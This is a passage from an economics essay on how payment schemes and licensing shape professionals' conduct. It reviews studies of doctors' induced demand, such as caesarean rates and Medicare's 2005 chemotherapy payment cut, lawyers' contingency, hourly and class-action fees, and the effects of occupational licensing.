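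That assumption may be wrong. Some doctors may have taken the request as a sign that the patient distrusted cheap pills in plastic bags, although the patients also said they hoped to pay less for the consultation. Doctors may also have expected pharmacies not to stock the cheapest versions. In either case, the request would have raised costs for some reason other than the doctor's indifference to them. But a doctor who was paying for the drugs would have had more reason to explain that the cheap ones work just as well.

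Half of the doctors saw insured patients and half saw patients who paid for themselves. Insurance had no measurable effect, unlike in the computer repair shops. But the experiment was so small that Lagarde and Blaauw could rule out only an effect large enough to double the value of the drugs.

Ignorance explains only part of the overtreatment. When Lagarde and Blaauw interviewed the doctors afterwards, 84% identified a virus as the cause of the illness, and only 22% thought antibiotics would probably speed up the patient's recovery. But 57% thought the patient would probably not come back if they didn't prescribe an antibiotic, and 61% said other doctors would prescribe one.

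These answers weaken the claim that the doctors had no financial reason to overtreat. A visit brought in about 412 rand, and all the drugs together cost about 101, so a doctor who expected to lose the patient might have been better off giving her the antibiotic. The experiment removed the profit on drugs but not the doctor's interest in keeping a paying patient. It can't show whether a doctor who gives the wrong treatment wants to please his patient or earn her next fee, and many doctors probably want both.

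Other evidence suggests that the problem can occur without private fees. In a companion study, Lagarde and Blaauw found similarly wasteful treatment in South Africa's public clinics. Gottschalk and colleagues describe a large Indian audit in which 70% of providers gave an unnecessary treatment, with high rates in both public and private care.

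## How doctors' pay affects the treatment they choose

Most of the South African doctors thought a patient with a cough would probably not come back unless she got an antibiotic. Health economists have worried more about patients who want a treatment only because a doctor has talked them into it. The standard definition, from McGuire's *Physician agency* (2000), is that a doctor induces demand when he influences what a patient asks for against his own view of her best interests.

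Induced demand therefore excludes both talking a frightened patient into an operation she needs and performing a needless operation that the surgeon sincerely believes in. Researchers rarely know what a doctor believed, so in practice they measure something broader, whether treatment changes when the doctor's pay does.

### How much persuasion is worth the money

Pauly (1980), in *Physician Information and the Consumer's Demand for Care*, argued that if patients believed everything their doctors told them, only scruples would stop doctors from raising demand for care to whatever level earned them the most. Pauly thought doctors preferred to tell the truth but were "willing to surrender some accuracy for some amount of money income" (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Physician behavior and demand inducement*).

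In the usual model, a doctor weighs income against his dislike of giving bad advice, which he dislikes because it troubles his conscience or because patients may find out and leave. The more bad advice he gives to raise his income, the more uncomfortable he becomes and the less he needs the next dollar. He stops when the extra income no longer outweighs the extra discomfort.

Suppose a surgeon earns all his income from one type of operation, at $1,000 each, and the value he puts on an extra dollar is inversely proportional to his income. If an insurer cuts the fee to $800, he earns 20% less for persuading a patient to have a needless operation, so he has less reason to do it. Economists call this the substitution effect. But if he performs the same number of operations, his income also falls by 20%, so each extra dollar matters 25% more to him and he has more reason to persuade patients.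 This is the income effect. In this example the two effects cancel exactly, because $800 × 1.25 = $1,000, and he persuades as many patients as before.

If the operation supplied only a tenth of his income, the cut would make him 2% poorer. He would value the next fee about as much as he valued $816 before the cut, so he would do fewer of these operations. If he had large debts and needed money more urgently as it ran short, the income effect could be the stronger one, and the pay cut would then lead him to operate more. In every case, he has more reason to sell other services whose fees have not changed, since those fees are now worth more to him.

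McGuire and Pauly (1991) showed that two familiar theories are extreme cases of this model. Doctors maximise profit if there is no income effect, and they aim for a target income and make up any loss if the effect is very strong. McGuire later concluded that the evidence contradicts the target-income theory.

The substitution effect does not prove that doctors persuade patients to have treatment. A builder fits more kitchens when kitchens pay better, even though his customers understand what they are buying. *Physician-Induced Demand* (Johnson, 2014) explains that a doctor with fully informed patients can also choose which services to offer, and the patients can accept or refuse them. But a profit-maximising doctor with such patients would not do more work merely because he had become poorer, since he would already be earning as much as he could. He would also have no reason to treat informed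 patients differently from others. Researchers have therefore looked for doctors who suddenly lost income and for patients who know what doctors know.

### Why more obstetricians seemed to cause more births

Early researchers compared places with many doctors to places with few. If more surgeons share the same patients, each earns less and has more reason to create demand for surgery. Johnson describes a 1978 study by Victor Fuchs in which a 10% increase in surgeons per person raised the amount of surgery by 3%.

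Surgeons may settle where people want more surgery, for example because insurance there is generous. Fuchs tried to avoid this problem by using features of a place that should attract surgeons without affecting the demand for surgery, such as its hotel receipts. But hotels may be busier in places where people are better insured. More surgeons can also shorten waits, which would lead patients to have more operations even if surgeons didn't persuade them to.

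Dranove and Wehner (1994), in *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths*, applied the same kind of method to childbirths, for which obstetricians can hardly create demand. Their results implied that more obstetricians caused more births. They attributed this to at least two faults in the method. It did not separate the supply of obstetricians from the demand for them, and it did not deal adequately with patients who cross into another area for care. Their result makes the earlier estimates hard to trust, though it doesn't show that surgeons never create demand.

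### Falling births and rising caesareans

The American birth rate fell by 13.5% between 1970 and 1982. The fall had little to do with obstetricians' medical advice, but it threatened their incomes. They could recover some of this income by performing more caesareans, which paid about 40% more than vaginal births in the late 1970s and often took less time. In *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery* (1994), Gruber and Owings used records of more than 250,000 births to test whether caesareans rose most in the states where births fell most.

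A 10% fall in a state's birth rate was associated with a rise of 0.97 percentage points in the share of births by caesarean. When birth rates recovered, the share fell. The association was stronger for privately insured mothers, whose caesareans earned obstetricians the most extra income, than for uninsured mothers, who often did not pay their bills.

The result barely changed when Gruber and Owings allowed for the possibility that the remaining births were riskier, using birth weight, newborn deaths and the share of first births. But they also found that doctors diagnosed distress in the mother or baby more often as births fell. This could mean that births had become riskier, or that obstetricians needed a diagnosis to justify a cesarean.

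The obstetricians recovered very little of their lost income by performing more caesareans. A 10% fall in births would have cost the average obstetrician, who handled 168 deliveries a year, about 5% of his income. In response, he would have performed fewer than two extra caesareans a year, worth about $940 at 1989 fees, or 0.5% of his income. Falling births explain only about 16% of the growth in first caesareans over the period, or 32% if the rising number of obstetricians was also an outside pressure on their incomes. Other causes may include new machines for monitoring the baby and the fear of lawsuits.

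### What doctors do when insurers change their fees

Caesareans also show the substitution effect. When Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, raised its fee for caesareans by 10%, caesareans among its patients rose by 8.4%, according to a 1999 study by Gruber and colleagues that Johnson reviews. Medicaid patients were a small part of most obstetricians' practices, so the higher fee hardly affected obstetricians' incomes. The result alone is therefore weak evidence that obstetricians persuaded patients to have the operation.

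In 1990 Medicare, the public insurance that covers most elderly Americans, cut its fees for procedures it considered overpriced. Winnie Yip's 1998 study of thoracic (chest) surgeons found that they recovered about 70% of the lost income by doing more procedures on both Medicare and privately insured patients. The surgeons who lost the most income increased their work the most, as would be expected if they were trying to replace it. Johnson considers this part of the study convincing.

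Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, found that a general 2% rise in Medicare fees led doctors to provide about 3% more care. They studied a change in 1997, when Medicare, which adjusts its fees for local costs, merged 210 payment regions into 89. The merger slightly raised fees in some places and lowered them in others, although doctors' own costs had not changed. American budget forecasters had assumed that doctors would make up 30% to 50% of a fee cut by providing more care, but these results suggest they would provide less.

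Differences in the size of the fee changes may explain much of the disagreement. The merger typically changed fees by less than 2%, too little to make many doctors feel poor, while the surgeons Yip studied lost a large part of their income from their main work. Clemens and Gottlieb also followed doctors for years, long enough for the doctors to change how they practised.

Fees strongly affected how much cataract surgery and colonoscopy doctors provided, where the decision often leaves room for judgement, but hardly affected dialysis and cancer procedures. This pattern suggests that doctors were weighing their patients' interests as well as their own. Among patients with heart disease, higher fees led to more care but no significant change in deaths, heart attacks or hospital stays, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

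### The chemotherapy pay cut of 2005

American cancer doctors buy many chemotherapy drugs themselves, give them to patients in their offices and bill the insurer. Medicare used to pay a percentage of the list price, which was often far above what the doctors paid. The markup on drugs supplied more than half of these doctors' net income. In 2004 Medicare's payments were 22% above cost on average, but from January 2005 it allowed only 6%. For a month's dose of paclitaxel, a common lung cancer drug, the payment fell from more than $2,270 to $225.

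Jacobson, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Physician Agency and Competition*, compared lung cancer patients diagnosed in the 11 months before the payment cut at the start of 2005 with those diagnosed in the 11 months after. The chance of receiving chemotherapy within a month of diagnosis rose by about 1.5 percentage points, from 16.6%. Nearly all of the increase occurred in doctors' offices. Hospital clinics, whose payments did not change until 2006, showed no such jump. Lower prices for patients are unlikely to explain the increase, because about 90% of Medicare patients had extra insurance that covered their share of the bill.

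Doctors also switched drugs. Among patients who had chemotherapy, the share who received paclitaxel fell by more than a fifth, while use of docetaxel rose by about 30%. A month's dose of docetaxel cost about $2,500, so a 6% markup on it was worth roughly $140, compared with $13 on paclitaxel. In *Expect the Unexpected?* (2010), an essay for the NIHCM Foundation, Jacobson and Newhouse explain both the increase in chemotherapy and the switch between drugs. Chemotherapy supplied so much of the doctors' income that the income effect outweighed the substitution effect, and they gave more of it. No single drug mattered as much to their income, so the substitution effect was the stronger one when they chose between drugs. This fits an earlier study of the old payment system by Jacobson, O'Malley and Earle (2006), which found that doctors with more generous payments chose more expensive drugs but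 were no more likely to give chemotherapy.

Treatment that doctors add to protect their incomes may still help patients. After the cut, the share of patients who died within six months fell by about 1.6 percentage points, from 46.9%. Survival improved more in the states where chemotherapy increased most, and more among older patients, whom doctors may have been undertreating. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that doctors had been withholding useful chemotherapy, or had honestly misjudged how much was best. If so, even doctors who meant to give too much treatment may have come closer to the right amount.

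The size of the benefit is less certain. Only about three more patients in every hundred received chemotherapy within three months. If these extra patients account for the whole improvement, chemotherapy must have kept about half of them alive past six months, which seems a lot to expect. Patients who would have had chemotherapy anyway also received more of it, and different drugs, which may have helped. The difference in deaths had disappeared after a year. Median survival rose from 261 to 284 days, or about 9%, before statistical adjustment, while the published version of the study, *Physician Agency and Patient Survival*, reports a gain of about 18% in median life expectancy. Neither figure includes the treatment's effect on quality of life.

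The same reform seems to have reduced some wasteful treatment. Colla and colleagues (2012) found in *Impact of Payment Reform on Chemotherapy at the End of Life* that chemotherapy became less common in the last 14 days of life, when it is more likely to harm than help. Medicare also cut its payment for a hormone treatment for prostate cancer by 64%. *The impact of provider payment reforms and associated care delivery models*, a review of such reforms in cancer care, reports that low-risk patients with no medical need for the treatment then became less likely to receive it.

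### Doctors as patients

If doctors profit from their patients' ignorance, a patient who is a doctor should be harder to exploit. Early comparisons were inconsistent. The Swiss survey of operations supported this prediction, but a 1974 American study found that doctors' families had at least as many operations as other professional families.

In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2015) studied mothers in California and Texas who were doctors. Childbirth is a good case to study because a woman in labour can hardly get a second opinion, but a doctor has usually spent part of her training on a maternity ward.

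Their model shows why even a few informed patients can restrain a doctor who can't tell which patients they are. Suppose he believes that a patient understands childbirth with probability p, and a caesarean earns him π more than a vaginal birth. An uninformed patient accepts whatever he recommends. An informed one refuses a caesarean she doesn't need and thinks less of him for suggesting it. Let d be how far the patient is from needing the operation. In the simplest version of the model, he recommends it anyway if

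(1 − p)π > 2pd.

The left side is the extra profit multiplied by the chance that she will accept the bad advice. The right side is the chance that she will recognise it, multiplied by the satisfaction he loses. The 2 appears because bad advice displeases her and he also forgoes the satisfaction that good advice would have given her. If p is one half, he recommends needless caesareans whenever d is below π/2. If p is nine tenths, that limit falls to π/18. If both kinds of delivery are equally profitable, he always gives the right advice. If caesareans lose him money, he recommends too few.

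Mothers who were doctors were 7% to 8% less likely to have a caesarean than other highly educated mothers. The difference came from caesareans that obstetricians decided on after labour had begun. Doctors in the specialties closest to childbirth had the fewest. The mothers who were doctors, and their babies, also had fewer health problems, so these mothers do not seem to have refused operations they needed. Their choice of hospital and obstetrician explained only about a fifth of the difference.

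Johnson and Rehavi then compared ordinary Californian hospitals with hospitals owned by a health maintenance organization, which paid 95% of its doctors a salary and bore the cost of each operation. Mothers who weren't doctors had more caesareans at the ordinary hospitals, where the operation was profitable, while mothers who were doctors had the same rate at both after allowing for risk. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, the two groups had similar rates of unplanned caesareans at the organization's hospitals and differed only at the ordinary ones.

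An obstetrician may take more care with a colleague out of courtesy, or because the colleague is more likely to sue, but both motives should also apply at hospitals with salaried doctors, where the gap was small. Mothers who choose those hospitals may differ from other mothers in ways the records don't show, and doctors are unusual patients. Even so, it is hard to think of another explanation that fits the whole pattern as well as doctors' profit and patients' ignorance do.

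Using undercover patients avoids the problem that doctors differ from other people. In the Chinese audit that Janet Currie and colleagues published in 2010, doctors had a financial reason to prescribe, and patients who gave no sign of knowing when drugs were appropriate got prescriptions 25% more often than those who did. But Johnson points out that a doctor might take a remark about unnecessary drugs to mean that the patient would rather not take drugs at all.

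### Doctors who own the scanner

Doctors can also earn money from treatment that someone else provides, by sending patients to a laboratory, scanner or clinic they partly own. Americans call this self-referral. Johnson reviews studies of diagnostic centres, day-surgery centres, specialist hospitals and imaging machines, and reports that doctors who had a financial stake recommended more patients for treatment. In Japan, where doctors both prescribe and sell drugs, they tended to prescribe the drugs with higher markups.

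A cardiologist can gain financially from recommending a procedure without owning a facility or equipment. Some cardiologists only diagnose blocked arteries, while others also do the procedures that open them. Afendulis and Kessler found in a 2007 study that patients of cardiologists who do both were more likely to have a procedure.

Doctors who believe strongly in scans are also more likely to buy a scanner, so ownership does not fully explain such differences. But Clemens and Gottlieb found modest evidence that higher Medicare fees also led non-radiologists to acquire MRI scanners. Once a doctor owns a scanner, each further scan costs him little, so a fee increase may affect his advice for years.

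### Fee-for-service, capitation and salary

Most of the doctors discussed so far earned a fee for each service. Under capitation, a doctor receives a fixed sum for each patient, whatever treatment the patient needs. A salaried doctor receives the same pay however many patients he treats.

| | What one more treatment does for the doctor | The likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | Earns him a fee | Too much of the treatments that pay best |
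| Capitation | Costs him time and perhaps money | Too little treatment |
| Salary | Costs him effort for no extra pay | Too little treatment |

The evidence broadly matches the table. A study by van Dijk and colleagues, described by The Incidental Economist, found that when the Netherlands introduced fee-for-service for patients with social insurance, doctor-initiated care rose more for them than for other patients. Johnson's review lists several studies in which doctors under capitation spent less time with patients and gave each one less care. Salaried doctors, and those whose bonuses depended on how much care they gave, also responded to incentives to do less.

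Patients who get less care do not always get too little. The Californian hospitals with salaried doctors performed fewer caesareans on mothers who were not doctors, which brought their rate closer to that of mothers who were, so many of the operations these hospitals avoided were probably unnecessary. A conscientious doctor with a limited budget would also treat some patients less in order to treat others more. Salaries do not remove the financial motive altogether, since the organization that owned the Californian hospitals gave extra pay to groups of doctors who stayed under budget.

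Equal markups would in theory avoid both errors, but insurers would have to know what each treatment costs the doctor, which is difficult even for a delivery. A caesarean takes more surgical skill than a vaginal birth but less time. Gruber and Owings cite a 1993 revision of Medicare's workload scale that rated vaginal birth as more work, while the version Johnson and Rehavi cite rates the caesarean higher. Equal markups also would not stop doctors from ordering extra visits or tests, since each would still earn them money.

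Insurers can also combine payment methods, so that the faults of one partly offset those of another. A paper on cancer care summarised in *Impact of oncologist payment method on health care outcomes, costs, quality* recommends a fixed sum with checks on the doctor's performance, and perhaps extra fees for complex cases. Johnson reports that rewards for performance can change what doctors do. But insurers can reward only what they can measure, and it is usually hardest to measure whether a patient needed the treatment.

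## How lawyers' fees separate their interests from their clients'

Lawyers who sue for money are easier to pay by results than doctors, because a recovery is measured in dollars, while the effect of a treatment is often unclear. A lawyer on a contingency fee takes a share of what the client recovers and earns nothing if the client recovers nothing. Clients who could never pay by the hour can therefore sue. But the lawyer bears the whole cost of his work and receives only part of what it brings in, so he may stop working sooner than is best for the client.

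### One more hour of work

Suppose an injured woman sues, and the other side offers her $300,000. Her lawyer could spend another 200 hours on the case and raise the settlement to $390,000. Each hour costs him $200, counting his staff and the other work he gives up. The extra work would cost $40,000 and bring in $90,000, so it is worth doing. But on a one-third fee, he would receive only $30,000 of the increase, which is $10,000 less than the work would cost him. He does better by telling her that $300,000 is a good offer. She decides whether to settle, but she probably relies on his advice.

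A lawyer who bills by the hour can profit from work that leaves his client worse off. If he charges $400 an hour and his costs are $200 an hour, 200 extra hours on a case add $80,000 to his client's bill and earn him a profit of $40,000. She gains $10,000 if the work raises her settlement by $90,000, but loses $60,000 if it raises the settlement by only $20,000. His profit is the same in both cases. On a flat fee, he loses $200 with every extra hour, however useful the hour is to her.

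| What 200 more hours bring | If they add $90,000 | If they add $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer and client together | Gain $50,000 | Lose $20,000 |
| Lawyer on a one-third fee | Loses $10,000 | Loses $33,333 |
| Client on a one-third fee | Gains $60,000 | Gains $13,333 |
| Lawyer at $400 an hour | Gains $40,000 | Gains $40,000 |
| Client at $400 an hour | Gains $10,000 | Loses $60,000 |
| Lawyer on a flat fee | Loses $40,000 | Loses $40,000 |
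| Client on a flat fee | Gains $90,000 | Gains $20,000 |

If an hour of a lawyer's time costs $200, the hour is worth working if it adds more than $200 to the settlement. But a lawyer who keeps a third of the settlement will work it only if it adds more than $600. A larger share narrows this gap. At 45%, he would work the hour if it added more than about $444. He would have exactly the right incentive if he bought the whole claim from his client, but she would then have to know what it was worth to judge his offer.

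The client could also offer the lawyer an extra $20,000 to keep working, which would leave both of them better off in the first column. But she would have to take his word that the work will bring in $90,000, and a lawyer who expected it to bring in nothing could tell her the same thing.

Hourly billing, like paying doctors for each service, rewards needless work (overtreatment), and it also lets a lawyer charge for hours he never worked (overcharging). A client reading the bill can hardly tell either from honest work, so nobody knows how common padding is. It tends to come to light when a judge has to approve the bill. In *Pomerantz Attys Accused Of Overbilling For Hawaii Utility Suit* (2026), Mehta reports that a federal judge cut nearly $5 million from the fees of investors' lawyers because they had "wildly overinflated" their hours.

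### Randomly assigned lawyers in Philadelphia

Most American states forbid contingency fees in criminal cases, so lawyers provided by the government to poor defendants work for a flat fee, an hourly rate or a salary. The lawyer's effect on a case is usually hard to measure because lawyers and clients choose each other. Since 1993, however, Philadelphia courts have assigned every fifth murder defendant who cannot afford a lawyer to the public defender's office, and the rest to private lawyers appointed by a judge.

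*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) used this rule to study more than 3,000 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. Some defendants changed lawyers, so the study based its estimates on the original assignment. Public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%. They did not reduce the total number of charges on which their clients were convicted, so many clients who escaped a murder conviction were probably convicted of something less serious. The differences looked much smaller when Anderson and Heaton applied the methods of earlier studies, which had no random assignment.

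The appointed lawyers in Philadelphia received a flat fee for preparing a case, $1,333 if it ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial. Lawyers in federal death penalty trials together spend an average of 1,889 hours on a case. Two appointed lawyers who together worked that long would have earned just over $2 an hour. A full day in court paid $400, so five days of trial paid as much as all the preparation. The lawyers and judges whom Anderson and Heaton interviewed said that appointed lawyers prepared relatively little and took more cases to trial. One appointed lawyer thought time with the client was "highly overrated". The public defenders met their clients repeatedly, which helped them persuade some to accept a plea bargain.

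The fee explains only part of the difference. Public defenders worked in pairs, with investigators and a budget for expert witnesses, while appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for the money. Appointed lawyers also depended on judges for their next case, and some of those interviewed said that judges preferred lawyers who got through cases quickly. Low pay kept many good lawyers away. Neither salaried defenders nor flat-fee lawyers earned more for an extra hour of preparation. But appointed lawyers could accept any number of cases, so they could raise their income by skimping on one to take another, which salaried defenders could not do.

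A 2017 change in North Carolina comes closer to isolating the effect of the fee. Six counties switched from paying appointed lawyers by the hour to paying a flat fee per case, set to keep average pay about the same. Lee (2021), in *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense*, compared them with counties that kept hourly pay. In the flat-fee counties, defendants became 11% more likely to be convicted and 37% more likely to go to jail or prison, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty. Lawyers reported 11% fewer hours, perhaps partly because they no longer gained anything by padding them. But they also became 36% more likely to finish a case on the day they first met the client, which a drop in padding would not explain.

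The evidence is mixed. Lee cites a 2018 study by Schwall, which found that after a similar change in South Carolina, lawyers' hours fell by 48% but defendants' results did not measurably change. Flat fees seem to have led to too many trials in Philadelphia and too many guilty pleas in North Carolina. Both results fit the incentives, because Philadelphia paid extra for each day in court and the North Carolina fee depended only on finishing the case.

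### A million clients with $20 each

In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. If a bank has overcharged a million customers by $20 each, none of them would hire a lawyer to get $20 back, but a lawyer can sue for all of them and ask for a share of the $20 million. No customer has much reason to check the lawyer's work either, because reading the settlement would take an evening, which most people value at more than $20. The settlement still binds everyone who does not opt out.

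The lawyer and the bank can take advantage of this. Suppose the bank is willing to pay $13 million, $10 million to the customers and $3 million to the lawyer. It could instead offer the customers $5 million and agree not to contest a $4 million fee for the lawyer. The bank saves $4 million, the lawyer gains $1 million, and the customers lose $5 million without noticing.

Competition between lawyers can further separate their interests from their clients'. If several lawyers have filed class actions against a bank over the same overcharge, the bank can look for the one who will settle for the least, and his settlement ends the other cases too. A lawyer who holds out for a fair sum may earn nothing. Fitzpatrick (2010), in *An Empirical Study of Class Action Settlements and Their Fee Awards*, notes that this is a particular concern when a court approves a class only for the purpose of settling.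 He found 688 class settlements that federal judges approved in 2006 and 2007, and 68% were of this kind. Judges did not award lower fee percentages in these settlements, but that does not show how often defendants had sought out a lawyer who would settle for less.

Lawyers can also make a small settlement look large by accepting coupons for the defendant's products instead of cash. If a company issues a million $10 coupons and customers use 5% of them, the customers get $500,000 in discounts. A fee of 25% of the $10 million face value would be $2.5 million, five times what the customers received. The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 tied such fees to the value of the coupons customers redeem, which would cut the fee in this example to $125,000.

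Cash can go unclaimed as well. A partner at Duane Morris, a firm that defends companies, says in the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that he has seen settlements in which fewer than 3% of class members took part. If the unclaimed money goes back to the defendant, a fee equal to a quarter of the full settlement may exceed everything the members received.

### Percentages and lodestars

Since the members cannot bargain over the fee, the judge sets it, either by awarding a percentage of the settlement or by multiplying the hours the lawyers reasonably worked by a reasonable hourly rate. Courts call that product the lodestar, and they may raise or lower it with a multiplier, often to compensate the lawyers for the risk of losing. A percentage can lead lawyers to settle too early, as in the first column of the table, while a lodestar can lead them to do needless work or pad their hours.

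In Fitzpatrick's data, judges set fees as a percentage of the settlement in 69% of cases and used a pure lodestar in only 12%. The percentages ranged from 3% to 47% and averaged 25.4%. Fees and expenses came to only about 15% of the $33 billion that defendants agreed to pay, because judges award smaller percentages in larger cases. In the $6.6 billion settlement over the collapse of the energy company Enron, for example, the lawyers received less than 10%. Lawyers who represent one person on a contingency fee usually take at least a third.

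Many judges combine the two methods by checking a percentage against the lodestar. Where Fitzpatrick could calculate the multiplier from such a check, it averaged 1.65, which he considered modest given the risk. At that multiplier, a lawyer who is paid only when he wins would need to win about 61% of his cases to earn as much as from ordinary hourly billing. But the check is reliable only if the lawyers' timesheets are accurate, and it may affect fees less than it appears to. Eisenberg and Miller (2004), in *Attorney Fees in Class Action Settlements*, found that the size of the clients' recovery explained fees better than the lodestar did, even in cases where the court had calculated one.

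### The judge as a substitute for the client

A class settlement takes effect only if a judge finds it fair, reasonable and adequate. Judges usually hear little opposition, because the lawyers on both sides want the deal approved and few class members use their right to object. When the AI company Anthropic settled with authors over pirated books, hundreds of thousands of potential class members received notice, according to Duane Morris, and the court received 54 objections or comments. Objectors in class actions have sometimes used the threat of delay to get the lawyers to pay them to drop their objections.

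In 2018, changes to Rule 23, the federal rule on class actions, addressed some of these problems. An objector now needs the court's approval to accept payment for dropping an objection. Judges must consider whether the two sides negotiated at arm's length, how well the money will reach members, and what the lawyers will be paid and when.

Judges can catch many exaggerated claims if they look closely. In a case against Google over its sale of users' data to advertisers, the settlement gave users a new privacy setting and no significant payment. The users' lawyers claimed it was worth $1.4 billion and asked for $128 million. The judge offered to wait and base the fee on how many people used the setting, but the lawyers declined. She awarded $21.9 million, according to Legal Newsline's *Judge: Results of Google RTB privacy deal exaggerated* (2026). Google helped her by objecting to the fee,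 which it would have to pay. When the fee comes out of the class members' money, the defendant has no such reason to object.

Experience seems to help judges too. Baker, Silver and Perino studied 424 settlements of investors' lawsuits and found that judges were more likely to cut lawyers' fees in courts that handled many such cases, according to a summary in California Attorney's Fees' *Class Actions*.

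In 1995, Congress encouraged courts to put the shareholder with the most at stake in charge of an investors' lawsuit, to improve supervision of the lawyers. A pension fund that has lost millions has good reason to negotiate the fee and read the settlement. In Fitzpatrick's data, lawyers in investors' cases received an average of 24.7% of the settlement, compared with 26.1% in other cases. But investors' settlements tend to be larger, and larger settlements have lower fee percentages, so the gap is weak evidence that large investors bargain well.

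### The State Street fees

The Arkansas Teacher Retirement System, a large investor of this kind, was the lead plaintiff in a class action against State Street, a Boston bank. The bank settled for $300 million, and Judge Mark Wolf awarded the lawyers about $75 million. In November 2016 a *Boston Globe* reporter contacted Ted Frank, a lawyer who campaigns against excessive class action fees, about double billing the newspaper had found. The lead law firm, Labaton Sucharow, then told the court that the lawyers had counted the hours of 17 temporary staff attorneys twice, according to HLLI's *Arkansas Teacher Retirement System v. State Street*, an account by a legal group that later argued for a lower fee. The duplicated hours came to more than $4 million.

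Wolf had relied on the lawyers' figures when he set the fee. In a *Memorandum and Order* of March 2017, he described a plan for Gerald Rosen, a former federal judge, to investigate the "accuracy and reliability" of the lawyers' statements to him. Rosen would serve as special master, an investigator who reports to the court. He also discovered that the lawyers had not disclosed a payment to attorneys who did no work on the case. Rosen recommended that the firms return up to $10.6 million, according to Mintz's *Special Master Recommends Return of $10.6 Million in Attorneys' Fees* (2018). The court eventually reduced the fee. When one of the firms appealed, Wolf asked the higher court to let him hire a lawyer to represent his court as "fiduciary for the class", or guardian of the members' interests.

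Ordinary class members could hardly have discovered any of this, since they had neither the timesheets nor the power to question the lawyers. Wolf had both, but he initially approved the fee, and the investigation began only after a newspaper noticed the double billing. His review worked much better once he knew where to look and had an experienced judge to spend more than a year on it, but few fee awards get that much attention.

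### Two large fee cuts in 2026

In July 2026 a federal judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. The authors' lawyers first asked for 25%, or $375 million, then lowered the request to $187.5 million after two judges expressed concern. The court awarded about $101.5 million, or 7%, because the lower request still implied a multiplier far above those in similar cases, according to Legal Newsline's *Judge gives final nod to $1.5B Anthropic settlement*. The first judge had complained that the two firms he appointed planned to share the fee with three others without his approval. The authors had more reason to pay attention than most class members, since each book was worth about $3,000 in the settlement. By April they had submitted claims for more than 91% of the works.

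A month earlier, a Hawaii judge had capped lawyers' fees at $222 million on a $4.03 billion settlement for victims of the 2023 Maui wildfire. The lawyers had sought $1 billion. WTOP News' *A Win For Survivors* (2026) reports that lawyers whose cases had trial dates before the settlement could take 10%, and others who had signed clients by then could take 8.33%. Those who signed clients afterwards could take only 3%, because they had done nothing to bring about the settlement.

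Cases in which lawyers take a large share of the money make the news, so they are a poor guide to ordinary cases. *Attorneys' Fee Awards in Delaware*, a study of ten years of awards in the state's main business court, found that the awards critics complain about were rare.

### Who should get the money?

Class actions can also be defended as a deterrent, regardless of how much the members receive. If nobody sues a bank that took $20 from each of a million customers, it keeps $20 million and has an incentive to do it again. The total it expects to pay deters it, whether the money goes to the customers or to their lawyer. Fitzpatrick uses a theory of this kind in *Do class action lawyers make too little?* to ask how much judges should award lawyers. Few people need compensation for a $20 loss, so on this view a larger fee costs the customers little and makes lawyers more willing to sue the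 next bank. Taken to its limit, the argument would give the lawyer the whole $20 million, which would also remove the lawyer's incentive to settle too early.

The argument is weaker where losses are large, as they were for the families in Maui, who needed the money. It also depends on lawyers suing companies that have done something wrong, and Fitzpatrick's settlement data show what companies agreed to pay but not how much wrongdoing the threat of a lawsuit prevented. The argument also doesn't justify a lawyer accepting a low settlement in return for a higher fee. In the earlier example, the bank paid $9 million instead of $13 million, so the deal weakened the deterrent as well as costing the customers $5 million.

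## What licensing does for quality

Changing how a dentist is paid does not help his patients if he never learned to read an X-ray. States deal with incompetence mainly through licensing. A licensing law sets the training and examinations an expert must complete, bans anyone else from practising, and lets a board revoke licences. The ban can exclude many practitioners. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate by the Illinois board of health that the state's 1877 law drove out at least 1,400 people without recognised medical degrees within a year.

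Arrow thought licensing gave patients some assurance that doctors were competent, while Friedman thought it mainly protected doctors' incomes. Later economists tried to work out when each would be right.

### When a minimum standard helps

In a 1979 paper, Leland argued that a market can lose its best experts if clients cannot recognise them. Suppose a town has equal numbers of good, middling and bad dentists. A visit is worth $1,000 to the patient if the dentist is good, $600 if middling and $200 if bad. The dentists could earn $700, $450 and $100 respectively for the same time in other jobs. Patients can't tell the dentists apart, so they will pay only $600, the value of an average visit. The good dentists leave for other jobs. The average visit is now worth $400, so the middling dentists leave too.

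| Who may practise | What patients will pay | Who stays | Total gain from one visit to each dentist who stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | $200 | Bad dentists | $100 |
| Good and middling dentists | $800 | Good and middling dentists | $450 |
| Good dentists only | $1,000 | Good dentists | $300 |

Barring the bad dentists brings the others back. But the good dentists would prefer to bar the middling ones too, because that would raise their own profit from $100 a visit to $300. Leland found that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. According to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist, he also accepted that certificates, which Friedman favoured, would probably work better than licences.

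The example works because the better dentists could earn more elsewhere. In a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Metzger made different assumptions about what suppliers could earn elsewhere and found that licensing was not always desirable.

Patients gain nothing in any row of the table, since they always pay exactly what an average visit is worth. The economist Jonathan Berk similarly argues in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) that prices are lower in a market with charlatans, so driving them out reduces competition and makes clients pay more. This is reasonable if clients know roughly how common charlatans are, but otherwise they may pay a good dentist's price to a bad one.

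Training may also make experts more careful. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, treated a licence as a rule that forces professionals to invest in skill, and found that this investment reduces the temptation to skimp on quality. For example, a dentist who can read an X-ray properly in two minutes has less reason to guess than one who needs half an hour. Shapiro also found that licensing tends to help clients who care a lot about quality and hurt those who would rather have something cheaper. Certificates, Friedman's alternative, tend to have the same effect.

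### Midwives and maternal deaths

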